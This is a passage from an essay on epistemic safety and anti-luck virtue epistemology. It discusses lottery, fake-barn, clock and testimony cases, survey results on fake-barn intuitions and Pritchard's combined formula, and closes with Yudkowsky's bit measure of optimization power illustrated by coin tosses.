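A woman holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery. After the draw, but before hearing the result, she concludes from the odds alone that she has lost. She is right, and her chance of being wrong was only one in a million, yet many people are reluctant to say that she knew. If she reads the winning number in a national newspaper, she does know, even though newspapers sometimes print mistakes, perhaps more often than once in a million times.

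If so, something other than the probability of being right must separate the two beliefs. On Pritchard's account, it is how close the error is. There is a very close world in which her ticket wins and she still concludes from the odds that she has lost. A misprint that led her to the same mistake would presumably require a larger change. Tracking also separates the two beliefs, because if her ticket had won, reading the newspaper would have changed her mind but considering the odds would not.

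Someone who accepts the lenient version of safety can't give this explanation. The woman's belief is true in all but about one in a million of the ways the draw could have gone, so it is true in most close worlds. The strict version gives the right result here but may rule out much ordinary knowledge. Suppose you parked your car in the street an hour ago and believe it is still there. If thieves sometimes work in that street, there is probably a close world in which your car has gone, and on the strict version one such world is enough for you not to know where it is.

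Pritchard's combined version handles both beliefs if the world where the ticket wins is very close and the world where the car is stolen is only fairly close. That seems plausible, but nobody has a measure of distance that establishes it. Without one, it is easy to decide first that the car owner knows and the ticket holder doesn't, and then place the worlds to match. *Non-Reductive Safety* also describes a lottery-style case in which a person's belief is safe even on the sophisticated versions, yet she lacks knowledge.

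### Fake barns and protected targets

Safety has had its greatest influence through a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976. Henry sees a barn while driving through the countryside. His eyesight is good, his view is clear, and he correctly believes that he is looking at a barn. But he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at the only real barn there. Many philosophers say that he does not know that it is a barn. Safety theorists can explain why he doesn't, since he could very easily have looked at a façade and formed a false belief in the same way.

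Henry's luck differs from that of the onlooker who mistakes a disguised dog for a sheep. The onlooker never sees the sheep that makes his belief true, so luck comes between his use of his eyes and his success. Pritchard calls this intervening luck. Henry does see the barn, but he has environmental luck, because he happens to be looking in a direction where his ability works, when it would have failed close by.

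Luck in getting one's evidence usually doesn't prevent knowledge. Guindon describes a diner who overhears one cook tell another that the bisque has gone bad. The diner is lucky to have heard it, but he still knows not to order the bisque.

*In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* (Kelp 2011) gives less exotic cases of environmental luck. Liz looks out of her kitchen window and sees her colleague Tony walk past. She doesn't know that Tony has an identical twin, who is visiting for the first time and is just around the corner. If she had looked a couple of minutes later, she would have seen the twin and taken him for Tony. Examples like this make it harder to dismiss Henry's case as a philosopher's invention.

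Pritchard used an archer to argue that the barn case is a problem for virtue epistemology. In Kelp's retelling, Archie, a skilled archer, picks a target at random on a shooting range and hits the centre. Unknown to him, all the other targets have force fields that would have repelled his arrow. Pritchard still regards the hit as Archie's achievement. No gust moved the arrow, and it hit the target because he shot well.

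Archie, like Henry, successfully uses an ability on the only nearby object it would work on, without knowing how lucky he is to have picked it. If Archie's hit is due to his skill, Henry's true belief should be due to his ability to recognize barns. If Henry still lacks knowledge, then a true belief can be due to ability without being knowledge. Pritchard concludes that intervening luck rules out both achievement and knowledge, while environmental luck rules out only knowledge.

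Sosa accepts the parallel but credits Henry with animal knowledge. On his view, Henry is right that his belief is apt, but not through any competence, because he could so easily have been looking at a façade. He therefore lacks reflective knowledge. People who deny that Henry knows have, according to Sosa, noticed a real defect but mistaken it for a lack of all knowledge.

Kelp objects with the case of Gina, a diamond expert. She picks up the one real diamond in a handful of fakes that only an elaborate laboratory procedure could detect, and her usual test indicates that it is real. Suppose she has false beliefs about how her test works, so she can never have reflective knowledge of its results. Then Sosa has to say that she has the same knowledge about this stone as she would if no such fakes existed. Kelp thinks she would know the stone is real only if there were no such fakes. He adds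 that if she knows, she should be entitled to tell a buyer that the stone is real, but doing so would be unwise when she is holding a handful of fakes.

The example of the buyer shows that something is wrong with Gina's position, but Sosa can say the problem is the risk. We might forbid her to vouch for the stone because the next one she picked up would probably fool her, while admitting that she was right about this one through skill. Kelp's argument about recognition is harder to answer. Recognizing a barn involves telling it apart from the other things around it, and Henry can't tell this barn from most of the nearby objects that look like barns.

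García Rodríguez (2018), in *Fake Barns and Our Epistemological Theorizing*, traces the disagreement to an ambiguity about which ability is meant. Henry's true belief manifests the ability to tell barns from cows, tractors and silos, but not the more demanding ability to tell them from façades as well. García Rodríguez compares Henry to a student who passes an exam by distinguishing the paintings of Velázquez from those of Goya and Murillo. Passing doesn't show that the student could spot a good forgery.

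This explains why philosophers who agree about every detail of the barn story can disagree about whether Henry's success is an achievement. But it applies to Archie too. His shot manifests an ability to hit ordinary targets, but he can't reliably hit the targets on this range. So the intuition that his hit is an achievement probably depends on our taking archery to be about ordinary targets.

Greco tries to justify treating the two men differently. Kelp reports that Greco defines an ability as a high rate of success across close worlds that share certain conditions and a certain environment, which we choose according to our practical purposes. Greco says the force fields are irrelevant to whether Archie can shoot, but misleading appearances are relevant to whether Henry can recognize barns, because we value cognitive abilities for helping us cope with such appearances. This may well describe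 how people talk, but it makes Henry's lack of an ability depend on our interests, so a person who only cared whether Henry could tell barns from silos would be free to say that he knows.

### What other people say about Henry

The argument from barns to safety relies on a shared judgement that Henry doesn't know. *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments* (Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people outside philosophy share it. The researchers recruited 234 people in public places, including streets in New Brunswick, New Jersey, and parks in New York City, and randomly gave each person one of four versions of a questionnaire.

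In every version, Gerald is driving with his young son and points out a cow and a house. A tornado has destroyed most buildings in the area, and the townspeople have replaced them with façades to keep the tourists coming. The house he points to is real. Half the versions say that he has not yet passed any façades, and the other half that he has already passed many. Participants then rated whether Gerald knows that he saw a cow, or whether he knows that he saw a house, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows"). The researchers kept the 169 people who correctly answered that Gerald thought he saw the object and that he did see it. The average ratings were:

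| What Gerald has passed | Knows he saw a cow | Knows he saw a house |
|---|---|---|
| No façades yet | 5.05 | 4.11 |
| Many façades | 5.19 | 4.51 |

People rated Gerald's knowledge of the house lower than his knowledge of the cow, and the overall difference was statistically significant. But the ratings for the house were still above the midpoint of 3, and the number of façades Gerald had passed made no detectable difference. Colaço and colleagues cautiously conclude that non-philosophers tend to attribute knowledge in such cases, although they warn that the meaning of a scale's midpoint is debatable.

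Participants disagreed more than the averages suggest. The standard deviations for the house were above 2 on a seven-point scale, and García Rodríguez notes that people used every point on it. The story is also less extreme than Goldman's, because it does not say that Gerald is looking at the only real house. Colaço and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why only a minority attributed knowledge in some conditions of an earlier experiment by Jennifer Wright, in which all the other barns were fake.

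They also found that participants over 30 rated Gerald's knowledge of the house 3.64 on average, while younger participants rated it 4.89. Both groups gave high ratings for the cow. The age effect attracted attention, but only 39 of the ratings for the house came from people over 30. According to *Further insights on fake barn cases and intuition variation*, later attempts to replicate the effect, including one with 196 participants, failed, so the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

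In a related 2015 study, Turri, Buckwalter and Peter Blouw tested how people attribute knowledge when something noticeable threatens the truth of a perceptual belief but fails to make it false. García Rodríguez reports that their participants were also divided over whether the person knew.

The surveys can't settle whether Henry knows, since both majorities and philosophers can be mistaken, but they do weaken his case as evidence. Guindon thinks the usual argument for safety is circular anyway. Philosophers say that safety is the right way to exclude luck because it explains why Henry lacks knowledge, and they say that he lacks knowledge because his belief could easily have been false. Someone who believes that Henry knows has no reason to accept either claim. The lottery case gives safety some support that doesn't depend on barns, but it doesn't support the version that requires truth only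 in most close worlds.

### Knowledge that was nearly lost

Other critics argue that people can know things they could easily have got wrong. Juan Comesaña's example is a Halloween party at Andy's house, which is hard to find. Andy has Judy stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come, so he tells Judy to give Michael the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy tells him the party is down the left road, and it is. Comesaña says the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have come as Michael and formed the same belief on the same basis when it was false.

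Christoph Kelp adapted a type of story Harry Frankfurt used in 1969 to argue about moral responsibility, in which someone stands ready to force a person's choice but never has to. In Kelp's version, Russell's enemy (a demon in later versions) wants him to believe it is 8:22 when he comes downstairs and looks at the grandfather clock. If Russell comes down at any other time, the enemy will do whatever it takes to make him believe this. But Russell comes down at 8:22 of his own accord, so the enemy does nothing, and the clock is working. Russell seems to know the time. If he had come down a minute later, he would have looked at the same clock and been wrong.

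Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking pure water next to a lottery winner who would have put a tasteless toxin in the glass if the ticket had lost. They say the drinker knows that the water is pure, although she would have believed the same about the poisoned water. They also describe a subject who nearly takes a drug that impairs memory, doesn't take it, and then forms a belief from memory. In their view, a threat that stays "purely counterfactual" does not prevent someone from knowing.

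Bogardus defends safety against all these cases. He thinks that each person was in danger of error before forming the belief, but not when forming it. He compares them to someone who nearly fails to find her gas mask as poisonous gas seeps under the door, but who can breathe safely once the mask is on. Likewise, once the guest has decided not to dress up as Michael, Judy's directions are a reliable guide for him. By the time Russell looks at the clock, his enemy has decided not to touch it, and by the time anyone drinks the water, the lottery has been won.

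This is a good answer to the Halloween case, but the same reasoning can suggest that Henry's danger has passed too. Once he is looking at the real barn, no façade is deceiving him, and his belief about that barn will be true. A safety theorist who thinks Henry is still in danger has to point out that the façades are still standing all around him, whereas nobody has altered Russell's clock. So what is actually in the believer's surroundings seems to matter, as well as what could easily have happened.

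Dario Mortini takes up this idea in his "environment-relative" safety condition, which Lara Crosas considers the best reply to Kelp's clock. Faria (2020), in *Is epistemic safety threatened by Frankfurt cases?*, defends a basis-relative condition, that someone who knows something on a certain basis could not easily have been wrong on that basis. A defender of this condition might say that reading a working clock is a different basis from reading a tampered one, although the two look the same to Russell.

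Baumann shows how such distinctions can go wrong. In his story, two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, always work in perfect masks of each other's faces. Frank sees a robber who looks like Nogood, but the mask slips and Frank sees that it is Gottit. Frank surely knows this. Yet in a close world he sees Nogood wearing his Gottit mask and wrongly believes that the robber is Gottit. Frank's belief is therefore unsafe if his method is "going by how the man looks". It is safe if his method is "going by how the man looks when he really is Gottit", but only because that description excludes the cases in which the belief is false. Describing methods this way makes every true belief safe, including the onlooker's belief about the sheep.

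Bogardus thinks philosophers often go wrong here by relying on a vague impression of which worlds are similar. He recommends starting from ordinary judgements about what would have happened and using those to work out which worlds are close. For example, we judge that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a catastrophe. A world with that catastrophe therefore counts as closer than one in which the wire fails and nothing happens, even though the second is in many ways more like ours. This advice is sensible, but it helps least in disputed cases, where people also disagree about the ordinary judgement.

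Despite his defence, Bogardus rejects safety because of a case in which the danger has not passed. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. Its sensor is sensitive to radiation, and this morning, against all odds, somebody has left a radioactive isotope nearby. When the isotope decays, which it may do at any moment, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 every day. Today she arrives at 8:22, the isotope has not decayed, and she reads the correct time from a working clock.

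Bogardus says Smith knows the time. But in many close worlds the clock has already frozen and she arrives a little earlier or later, so she falsely believes that it is 8:22. He concludes that a threat that has not yet taken effect makes a belief unsafe but does not necessarily prevent knowledge.

A philosopher who says that Henry doesn't know can say the same about Smith, since each has a working ability and a good view of a genuine object in a setting where error was very likely. Zhao (2025), in *Safety and Future Dependence*, points out that safety theorists could easily deny the intuitions behind most of these objections. Zhao therefore argues, without using those intuitions, that either some knowledge is unsafe or whether someone knows something now may depend on what happens in the future. Bogardus had also noticed that safety at a time depends on what would probably happen then or soon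 afterwards. A defender of safety might accept some dependence of this kind, but it would be strange if Smith's knowledge of the time could depend on anything that happens after she has looked.

Timothy Williamson has a more drastic way of avoiding counterexamples. He also says that a person who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, but he uses our judgements about knowledge to help decide which cases count as similar. As Bogardus observes, no example can then refute him, since anyone who judges that Smith knows will judge that the cases in which the clock is frozen are not similar enough. But then we can't use the condition to decide whether Smith or Henry knows, which was its purpose.

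### Luck in other achievements

Guindon asks whether achievements other than knowledge that exclude luck must also be safe, and takes justified belief as his main example. In a case he borrows from Turri, two jurors know the same four facts, including that Mr Mansour threatened the victim and that his fingerprints were on the weapon, which together make it overwhelmingly likely that he is guilty. Miss Proper concludes that he is guilty because of this evidence. Miss Improper reaches the same conclusion because she reads in tea leaves that the evidence makes his guilt likely. Both have good reasons to believe he is guilty, but only Miss Proper's belief is justified, because she bases it on those reasons properly.

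A justified belief therefore can't rest on a lucky match between a conclusion and the evidence. But Guindon argues that a justified belief is compatible with what he calls modal luck, which is luck in being in a possible world where nothing undermines the achievement. To adapt the example, suppose that Miss Proper owns tea leaves and nearly consulted them that morning. She reasons well in the actual world, but in a very close world she reasons as badly as Miss Improper. It would be odd to call her belief unjustified because of what she almost did.

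Guindon says that the same is true of morally worthy actions, which a person must do for the right reasons and not by accident. Someone who returns a lost wallet because it belongs to somebody else deserves credit even if a small change in her morning would have led her to keep it. Guindon thinks at least some knowledge is an achievement of this normative kind, so he expects it to tolerate modal luck too, unless someone can show why knowledge should be different. He admits that this conclusion does not strictly follow.

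The two cases may differ. Miss Proper could easily have reasoned badly, though in fact she reasoned well. Henry would have reasoned just as well in front of a façade, but his belief would have been false. Because a justified belief can be false, we can learn little from the example of the jurors about how secure the match between belief and world must be for knowledge. Guindon's comparison is more effective against the claim that a competent success could not easily have been a failure, since Archie's bullseye and the return of the wallet might easily not have happened, yet both are to the credit of the people responsible.

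## Requiring both safety and ability

If the driver among the fake barns lacks knowledge, a belief can be true through ability without being safe. Pritchard (2012) argues in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* that a belief can also be safe without being true through ability. He concludes that knowledge must meet two separate conditions, one that excludes luck and one that requires ability.

Philosophers have often treated the two requirements as one, and Pritchard explains why. The obvious way to avoid being right by luck is to use an ability, and if a person is right because of an ability, you would expect luck to have had little to do with it. Pritchard had earlier defended the view that knowledge is just true belief that meets a good enough anti-luck condition, and he calls his change of mind an "apostasy".

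### Temp and his helper

Temp finds out how warm a room is by looking at a thermometer. He has no reason to distrust it, but it is broken, and its readings fluctuate randomly within a certain range. A helper hidden in the room controls the thermostat and, whenever Temp looks at the thermometer, makes the room's temperature match the reading. Every belief Temp forms this way is therefore true.

Pritchard says that Temp does not know the temperature, and it is hard to disagree, even though Temp's beliefs are safe. Another of Pritchard's characters, Mathema, works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that gives random answers. It happens to show 156, so his belief is true, but it is not safe, because the same method gives him a wrong answer in many close worlds. Temp's thermometer is as useless as Mathema's calculator, and his beliefs are safe only because a helper changes the temperature of the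 room to match the reading. A helper could not do the same for Mathema, because the product of 12 and 13 is fixed.

Pritchard points out that Temp also passes the tracking test. If the temperature had been different, the thermometer would have shown a different reading, and Temp would have believed that instead.

Pritchard thinks the problem is that Temp's beliefs have the wrong direction of fit with the facts. When someone reads a working thermometer, the room's temperature determines the reading, and she believes the reading, so her belief fits the room. In Temp's case, the helper makes the room fit the reading. You could not tell these cases apart from a list of beliefs and temperatures, because the two would match in both cases. The safety condition requires belief and fact to match in close possible worlds too, but it does not specify which adjusts to the other.

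Pritchard concludes that rewording the safety condition will not help, because no modal condition of the sort that excludes luck can specify a direction of fit. A different sort of modal condition could detect it, however. Suppose someone opens a window while Temp is in the room. A working thermometer would soon show a lower temperature, but Temp's would keep fluctuating at random, and the helper would turn up the heating. This difference concerns what happens in other possible situations, so a modal test that covered the right changes could detect it, but it would no longer be a test for luck.

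Epistemologists have long disagreed about whether people who know something must have good reasons that they can call to mind. The stock example is a chicken-sexer who reliably sorts male chicks from female ones but has no such reasons for her judgements. Both sides can agree that Temp lacks knowledge, even if he has excellent reasons to trust the thermometer.

Helpers can protect actions as well as beliefs. Suppose a basketball player has no skill and shoots wildly, but a guardian angel steers every shot into the basket. He could not easily have missed, because the angel would have corrected any shot he took. Archie, the skilled archer who happened to choose the one target without a force field, is the opposite case, since he had the skill but could easily have missed.

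The player's lack of skill is surprisingly hard to explain, since his disposition to succeed is perfectly stable for as long as the angel stays with him. Kvanvig (2010), in *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, quotes a definition by Sosa that offers an explanation, on which a competence has "a basis resident in the competent agent". The player's success instead has its basis in the angel, and the truth of Temp's beliefs has its basis in the helper. Definitions of optimization must also account for helpers, because they need to settle which part of a system is responsible for its success.

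A basis inside the person is not enough, though. Pritchard takes an example from Alvin Plantinga in which a man called Alvin has a brain lesion that causes people who have it to believe they have a brain lesion. A belief formed this way can't be false, and its basis is in Alvin's own head, but Pritchard denies that Alvin knows he has a lesion. On Pritchard's account, an ability must be reliable and must also fit in with the person's other ways of forming beliefs, and the lesion works independently of them. Alvin's belief has the right direction of fit, since the lesion produces the belief and nobody adjusts his brain to match what he thinks. So an ability must add more to safety than direction of fit.

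### The visitor to Chicago

Temp and Alvin cause little trouble for virtue epistemologists, who can say that neither reaches the truth through an ability. They have more difficulty with Jennifer Lackey's story of a visitor to Chicago, which Gardiner quotes in *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience*. Morris has just arrived at the railway station and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult who comes along, who turns out to be a resident with an excellent knowledge of the city. The resident tells him that the tower is two blocks east of the station, and Morris believes it without hesitation.

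Morris seems to know where the tower is. If he doesn't, people also fail to know much of what they have learned by asking others. But the resident's ability explains why Morris's belief is true better than Morris's own ability does.

Morris presumably contributed something to his own success. Pritchard describes a similar traveller, Jenny, and observes that she would not have asked an obvious tourist and would have been wary of a shifty or plainly absurd answer. A virtue epistemologist can therefore give such travellers some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much credit knowledge requires.

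Suppose the person's own abilities must be the main reason her belief is true. This excludes Smith and the onlooker, who were right mainly by coincidence. But it also excludes Morris, who was right mainly because of the resident.

Now suppose that a knower's abilities need only be part of the reason for her true belief. Morris then knows where the tower is, but the onlooker also knows that there is a sheep in the field, since he used his eyes and would not have had a true belief otherwise. Gardiner and Pritchard both illustrate this half of the dilemma with the driver among the fake barns, whose eyesight contributes at least as much to his success as Morris's judgement does to his. That example won't worry someone who thinks the driver knows, but almost nobody thinks that Smith or the onlooker knows.

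Requiring an intermediate share of credit doesn't help either, if credit depends on how much the person contributes. Smith counted the coins, weighed what the president told him and drew a valid conclusion, while Morris asked a question and believed the answer. Smith would therefore meet any requirement that Morris meets.

Greco measures credit by salience. He thinks a person's abilities are salient by default, because people rely on one another for information and so care who is a good source. He also claims that judgements about knowledge vary with judgements about salience. Gardiner argues that the two can move in opposite directions. In one example, Phyllis is at a physics convention and asks the hotel's receptionist a specialized physics question. The receptionist happens to know that an expert is nearby and calls the expert over to answer it. Phyllis now knows the answer, although asking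 a receptionist was foolish. If other physicists are listening and would correct a mistake, it is even clearer that she knows, and her abilities matter even less.

Gardiner's Maud is a mathematician who has worked alone for months and correctly solved a hard problem. Her abilities are as salient as anyone's could be, yet it is doubtful that she knows the solution is right before somebody has checked it. As her colleagues verify the result, her claim to know becomes stronger while her share of the credit shrinks. This example is less clear than the one about Phyllis, because Maud realizes she should have her work checked, and her own doubts may be why we hesitate to say she knows. But the Phyllis example is enough to refute the claim that knowledge and salience go together.

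Gardiner suggests that people are really judging whether someone is competent enough, given how hard the question is and how friendly her surroundings are. This fits the case of Morris, who needs very little competence to learn the way to a famous building from a helpful resident.

### Sharing the credit

Greco has defended the view that travellers like Jenny deserve enough credit for their true beliefs to count as knowing. As Pritchard reports the argument, Greco compares her to a footballer who scores an easy goal after brilliant play by someone else. The goal is still the scorer's achievement, so Jenny should still get credit for her true belief even though she relied on the informant's knowledge.

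Pritchard replies that Jenny forms her belief mainly by trusting someone, which is more than just getting help. He contrasts her with a person who reads a road sign in a city. That person also depends on other people's skill, but has many independent grounds for believing what road signs say. The contrast seems smaller than Pritchard makes it, because most travellers also have grounds for believing residents who give directions, such as knowing that people seldom lie about the way to a well-known place.

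Greco's comparison has another weakness. Football's conventions normally give credit for a goal to whoever touched the ball last, even if it bounced in off his back. Credit for scoring is therefore a poor guide to credit for ability, which is the kind of credit Greco needs.

Sosa gives up the idea that most of the credit must go to one person. According to Kvanvig, he holds in his 2007 book that partial credit is enough, and that the correctness of a belief based on testimony can be due to "a complex social competence only partially seated in that individual believer". On this view, Morris and the resident share the credit for Morris's correct belief. Pritchard reports that Sosa calls this a kind of "distributed" knowledge, but finds it unclear why Jenny's own abilities in particular should get the credit for her success.

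Sosa's answer is better than Greco's because it can separate Morris from Smith without measuring how much each person contributed. The combined competence of Morris and the resident explains why Morris's belief is true. Smith and the president's combined competence doesn't explain why Smith was right, because the president was wrong about the job and neither man had counted the coins in Smith's pocket.

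But shared credit makes it harder to exclude Temp. He reads the thermometer competently, the helper controls the thermostat competently, and together their competences explain why his beliefs are true. Temp's unawareness of the helper is not enough to exclude him, since people who read ordinary thermometers are usually unaware of whoever made and calibrated them. Sosa could reply that the resident had found out where the tower was, while the helper changed the room to match the reading. But then knowledge also requires the right direction of fit, which shared credit does not ensure.

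Kvanvig thinks that if partial credit is enough for knowledge, Sosa must also grant knowledge to the driver among the fake barns. Young children learn much of what they know from other people, and their own abilities contribute only a little. If that is enough for them, Kvanvig argues, the driver's eyesight is enough for him. Sosa accepts this but says the driver lacks reflective knowledge. He says the same about someone who sees a red surface in normal light when a joker who controls the lighting could just as easily have shown her a white surface in red light.

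Kvanvig doubts that a lack of reflective knowledge can explain what seems wrong in these cases. People rarely reflect on what they see, so most ordinary perception lacks it too. Sosa answers that reflective knowledge is at least possible in ordinary conditions, whereas the joker makes it impossible, because the person could too easily be wrong that the lighting is normal. Kvanvig objects that Sosa already counts her belief about the colour as apt even though it could easily have been false, and he sees no reason why a belief about her own knowledge must be more secure. Sosa seems to need a safety requirement for the second belief, and he has not explained why it doesn't apply to the first.

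### Pritchard's combined formula

Pritchard thinks that virtue epistemologists get into this trouble because they expect ability to exclude luck as well. He therefore gives each task to its own condition, and calls the resulting view anti-luck virtue epistemology. On this view, a person knows something if and only if:

- she has a safe true belief about it, and
- this belief is the product of her relevant cognitive abilities, so that her safe success is to a significant degree creditable to her.

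Because the safety condition excludes Gettier cases, Pritchard can relax the ability condition. Jenny's abilities don't have to be the main reason she is right, as long as they contribute significantly.

| Case | Safe | Product of ability | Knowledge on Pritchard's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and the ten coins | No | Yes | No |
| The driver among fake barns | No | Yes | No |
| The lottery ticket | No | Yes | No |
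| Temp | Yes | No | No |
| Alvin | Yes | No | No |
| Morris in Chicago | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table includes the lottery ticket because it is awkward for those who require ability to be the main explanation of why a belief is true. The ticket holder reasons well from the odds that she has lost, and she is right. Nothing unusual happens to take the credit away from her reasoning, so on that view she should know that she has lost. Pritchard, who also requires safety, can say that she doesn't know because her belief is unsafe.

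His verdict on Morris depends on Morris's surroundings. If the residents had agreed to mislead visitors and Morris happened to ask the only honest one, Morris would have used the same abilities and received the same answer, but his belief would be unsafe and he would not know the way.

One could try to do without the safety condition by saying that the driver lacks the ability to recognize barns in a district full of façades. Pritchard objects with the example of a pianist playing in a room surrounded by water, where the walls could give way at any moment. She could easily have been underwater, where she couldn't play, but she is still using her ordinary ability to play the piano. He thinks the driver is likewise using his ordinary ability to spot barns. This is convincing about the pianist, but less so about the driver if, as Kelp's argument suggests, an ability to recognize barns depends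 on what else is in the area.

### Is the safety condition ad hoc?

Greco has charged that Pritchard's safety condition is ad hoc, added only to get the right answers. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Purifying Impure Virtue Epistemology*, calls accounts "impure" if they add a separate anti-luck principle to the intellectual virtues, but he describes these principles as independently motivated. That seems right about safety, which philosophers had defended as a response to lotteries and scepticism before Pritchard combined it with ability. The charge is better put as a question about achievement. If knowledge were simply success through ability, it would be the same kind of thing as a good archer's bullseye. Pritchard counts Archie's hit as an achievement even though it was unsafe, so he has to explain why knowledge also requires safety.

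His explanation starts from Edward Craig's story about why people might have come to have a concept of knowledge. The members of a society without the concept need to pick out good informants, such as a man on a hill who can see what is happening in the valley, so they introduce a word for people like him. At first they use it only about others and consider only what could cause error in the actual circumstances, such as fog. Over time they apply it to themselves too, and begin to consider errors that could have occurred but didn't.

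Virtue epistemologists have often cited this story in their own support, since a good informant seems to be someone with a reliable ability. Pritchard argues that "reliable informant" is ambiguous. It can mean someone who has a reliable ability or someone whose information you can rely on, and he gives examples of people who are one but not the other. In one, a man wrongly believes that he is clairvoyant, and his powerful wife fixes horse races to match his predictions so that he will go on believing it. If you know this, you can rely on his tip for tomorrow's race, although he has no ability to predict races. In the other, a person is good at recognizing barns, but a trustworthy source has wrongly told you that the area is full of barn façades. You can't rely on what this person tells you about barns, because you have no way of finding out that your source was mistaken. Pritchard expects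 a concept that grew out of our interest in both kinds of informant to require ability and exclude luck.

The story makes it plausible that people care about both safety and ability, but the second example doesn't show that they care about safety. There are no façades in the area, so the informant's belief about the barn is perfectly safe, and the problem is what you have heard about him. The horse race example has a similar flaw, because your confidence in the tip rests on what you know about the wife's power over the races. Her husband only tells you which horse she will choose.

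The objections to safety also apply to the combined formula. On Pritchard's view, Bogardus's Smith does not know the time when she reads it correctly from a working clock that could freeze at any moment. Anyone who thinks she does know it has to reject the formula, whether or not Smith meets its ability condition.

### Are the two conditions independent?

In *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Carter accepts that a safe belief need not come from ability. His example is Keith Lehrer's True Temp, a character in whom a device implants correct beliefs about the temperature. But he thinks Pritchard has failed to show that a belief can come from ability without being safe.

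Carter's argument depends on the difference between "I have a true belief" and "my belief is true". Emma learned an obscure fact about Napoleon from a good history professor. She was in the class only because of a computer error, so she is lucky to have this true belief. But given how she formed it, it isn't by luck that the belief is true, so she has knowledge. When philosophers say that knowledge excludes luck, they mean luck in the belief's being true. Carter argues that credit should work the same way, so that knowledge requires the belief to be true because of ability, and not merely that the person has a true belief because of ability.

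He then proposes that an attempt's success is not primarily creditable to the performer's abilities if, holding fixed everything those abilities contributed, the attempt still fails in most nearby worlds. Carter's example is a skilled golfer who hits the ball 300 yards straight into the hole. The golfer's skill explains why the ball landed close to the hole, but not why it went in, since the same stroke would usually have left it nearby. By the same rule, Archie deserves credit for hitting a target, but not for the success of the shot he fired, and the driver doesn't deserve credit for the truth of his belief about the barn. If so, requiring enough credit already excludes environmental luck, and Pritchard's case for a separate safety condition fails.

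The parallel between luck and credit is appealing, but Carter's argument depends mostly on his rule that we decide how much credit to give by looking at nearby worlds. He has shown that credit excludes unsafe success if we accept this rule. But the rule is close to a safety condition applied to the performance, so Pritchard could reply that it brings in his first condition under another name. The rule is probably also too strict. Many of Pujols's home runs would have been easy catches if the pitch had been slightly different, but people still credit the home runs to his power.

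Carter's argument also does not resolve the case of Morris. Morris may deserve credit for having a true belief, because he decided to ask, but the resident deserves most of the credit for its truth. Carter sets testimony aside because it bears on whether knowledge requires this much credit, not on whether credit excludes luck. That is reasonable in a reply to Pritchard's argument for two independent conditions, but a virtue epistemologist who adopts Carter's reading still needs something like Sosa's shared credit to account for cases like Morris's.

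Pino, in *Competencia, Seguridad y Situación en el Fiabilismo de Virtudes*, reaches a similar conclusion from Sosa's idea that a complete competence includes a suitable situation. He argues that this requirement already contains the safety condition, which makes a separate safety condition "somewhat trivial". The argument works if a district full of façades is an unsuitable situation for recognizing barns. But Sosa considers the driver's belief apt, so he must think the situation is good enough.

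*Dispositional Robust Virtue Epistemology versus Anti-luck Virtue Epistemology* defends Pritchard's side against a rival account that explains knowledge by the believer's dispositions alone. It argues that this account can't accommodate what it calls the epistemic dependence of knowledge. It relies partly on testimony and partly on a "Twin Earth" argument, which compares people who are alike in themselves but live in different surroundings.

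### Does the formula really exclude Temp?

Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, argues that a belief can satisfy Pritchard's formula and still not be knowledge. He adds that the ability condition doesn't guarantee the right direction of fit, even though Pritchard adopted it for that purpose. Kelp argues that the formula gives the wrong verdict on Temp himself.

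Temp chooses a sensible way of finding out the temperature and reads the display correctly. If he misread it, he would be wrong, and he would presumably stop trusting a thermometer that showed the room to be boiling. Jenny does little more when she picks a sensible-looking stranger and listens to the answer. If her contribution is significant enough for knowledge, Temp's seems to be too, and since his beliefs are safe, the formula implies that he knows. The correctness of his beliefs depends partly on his ability to read a thermometer, although Pritchard says it has nothing to do with Temp's abilities. Pritchard could answer that the helper deserves most of the credit. But the resident deserves most of the credit in Morris's case, and Pritchard relaxed the ability condition so that this would not matter.

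Hudson, in *Saving Pritchard's anti-luck virtue epistemology*, agrees with Kelp that the formula as it stands should count Temp as knowing, and finds weaknesses in three arguments that Pritchard has used to show otherwise. Hudson says that if Pritchard wants to keep denying that Temp knows, he should add a "true description" requirement, which Hudson defends while admitting that it is controversial. But Temp was Pritchard's main reason for requiring ability as well as safety. If excluding him takes a further requirement, the argument for the ability condition depends much more on Alvin, whose belief has the right direction of fit and who has no helper.

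## Measuring optimization by its results

Mathema got the right answer to 12 × 13 from a broken calculator, so Pritchard denies that he knows it. Someone who saw only the answer would find nothing wrong with it. Similarly, the best-known measure of optimization depends on how good an outcome is, not on how it came about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008).

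### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky thinks of an optimizer as something that steers the world towards outcomes it ranks highly. To measure its success, he ranks the possible outcomes by its preferences, counts those at least as good as the one it reached, and divides by the total. If this share is p, the optimization power is −log₂ p bits, so a smaller share means greater optimization power.

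Each extra bit means the share of outcomes at least as good has halved. With eight equally probable outcomes, the best scores 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is as good. The second best scores 2 bits and the worst scores 0. If some outcomes are more probable than others, p is the probability of doing at least as well when no optimizer is at work. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, calls these probabilities without an optimizer the default distribution.

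Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twenty times and wants as many heads as possible.

| Result | Chance of doing at least as well | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 heads | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| 19 heads | 1 in 49,932 | 15.6 bits |
| 15 heads | 1 in 48 | 5.6 bits |
| 10 heads | 59 in 100 | 0.8 bits |

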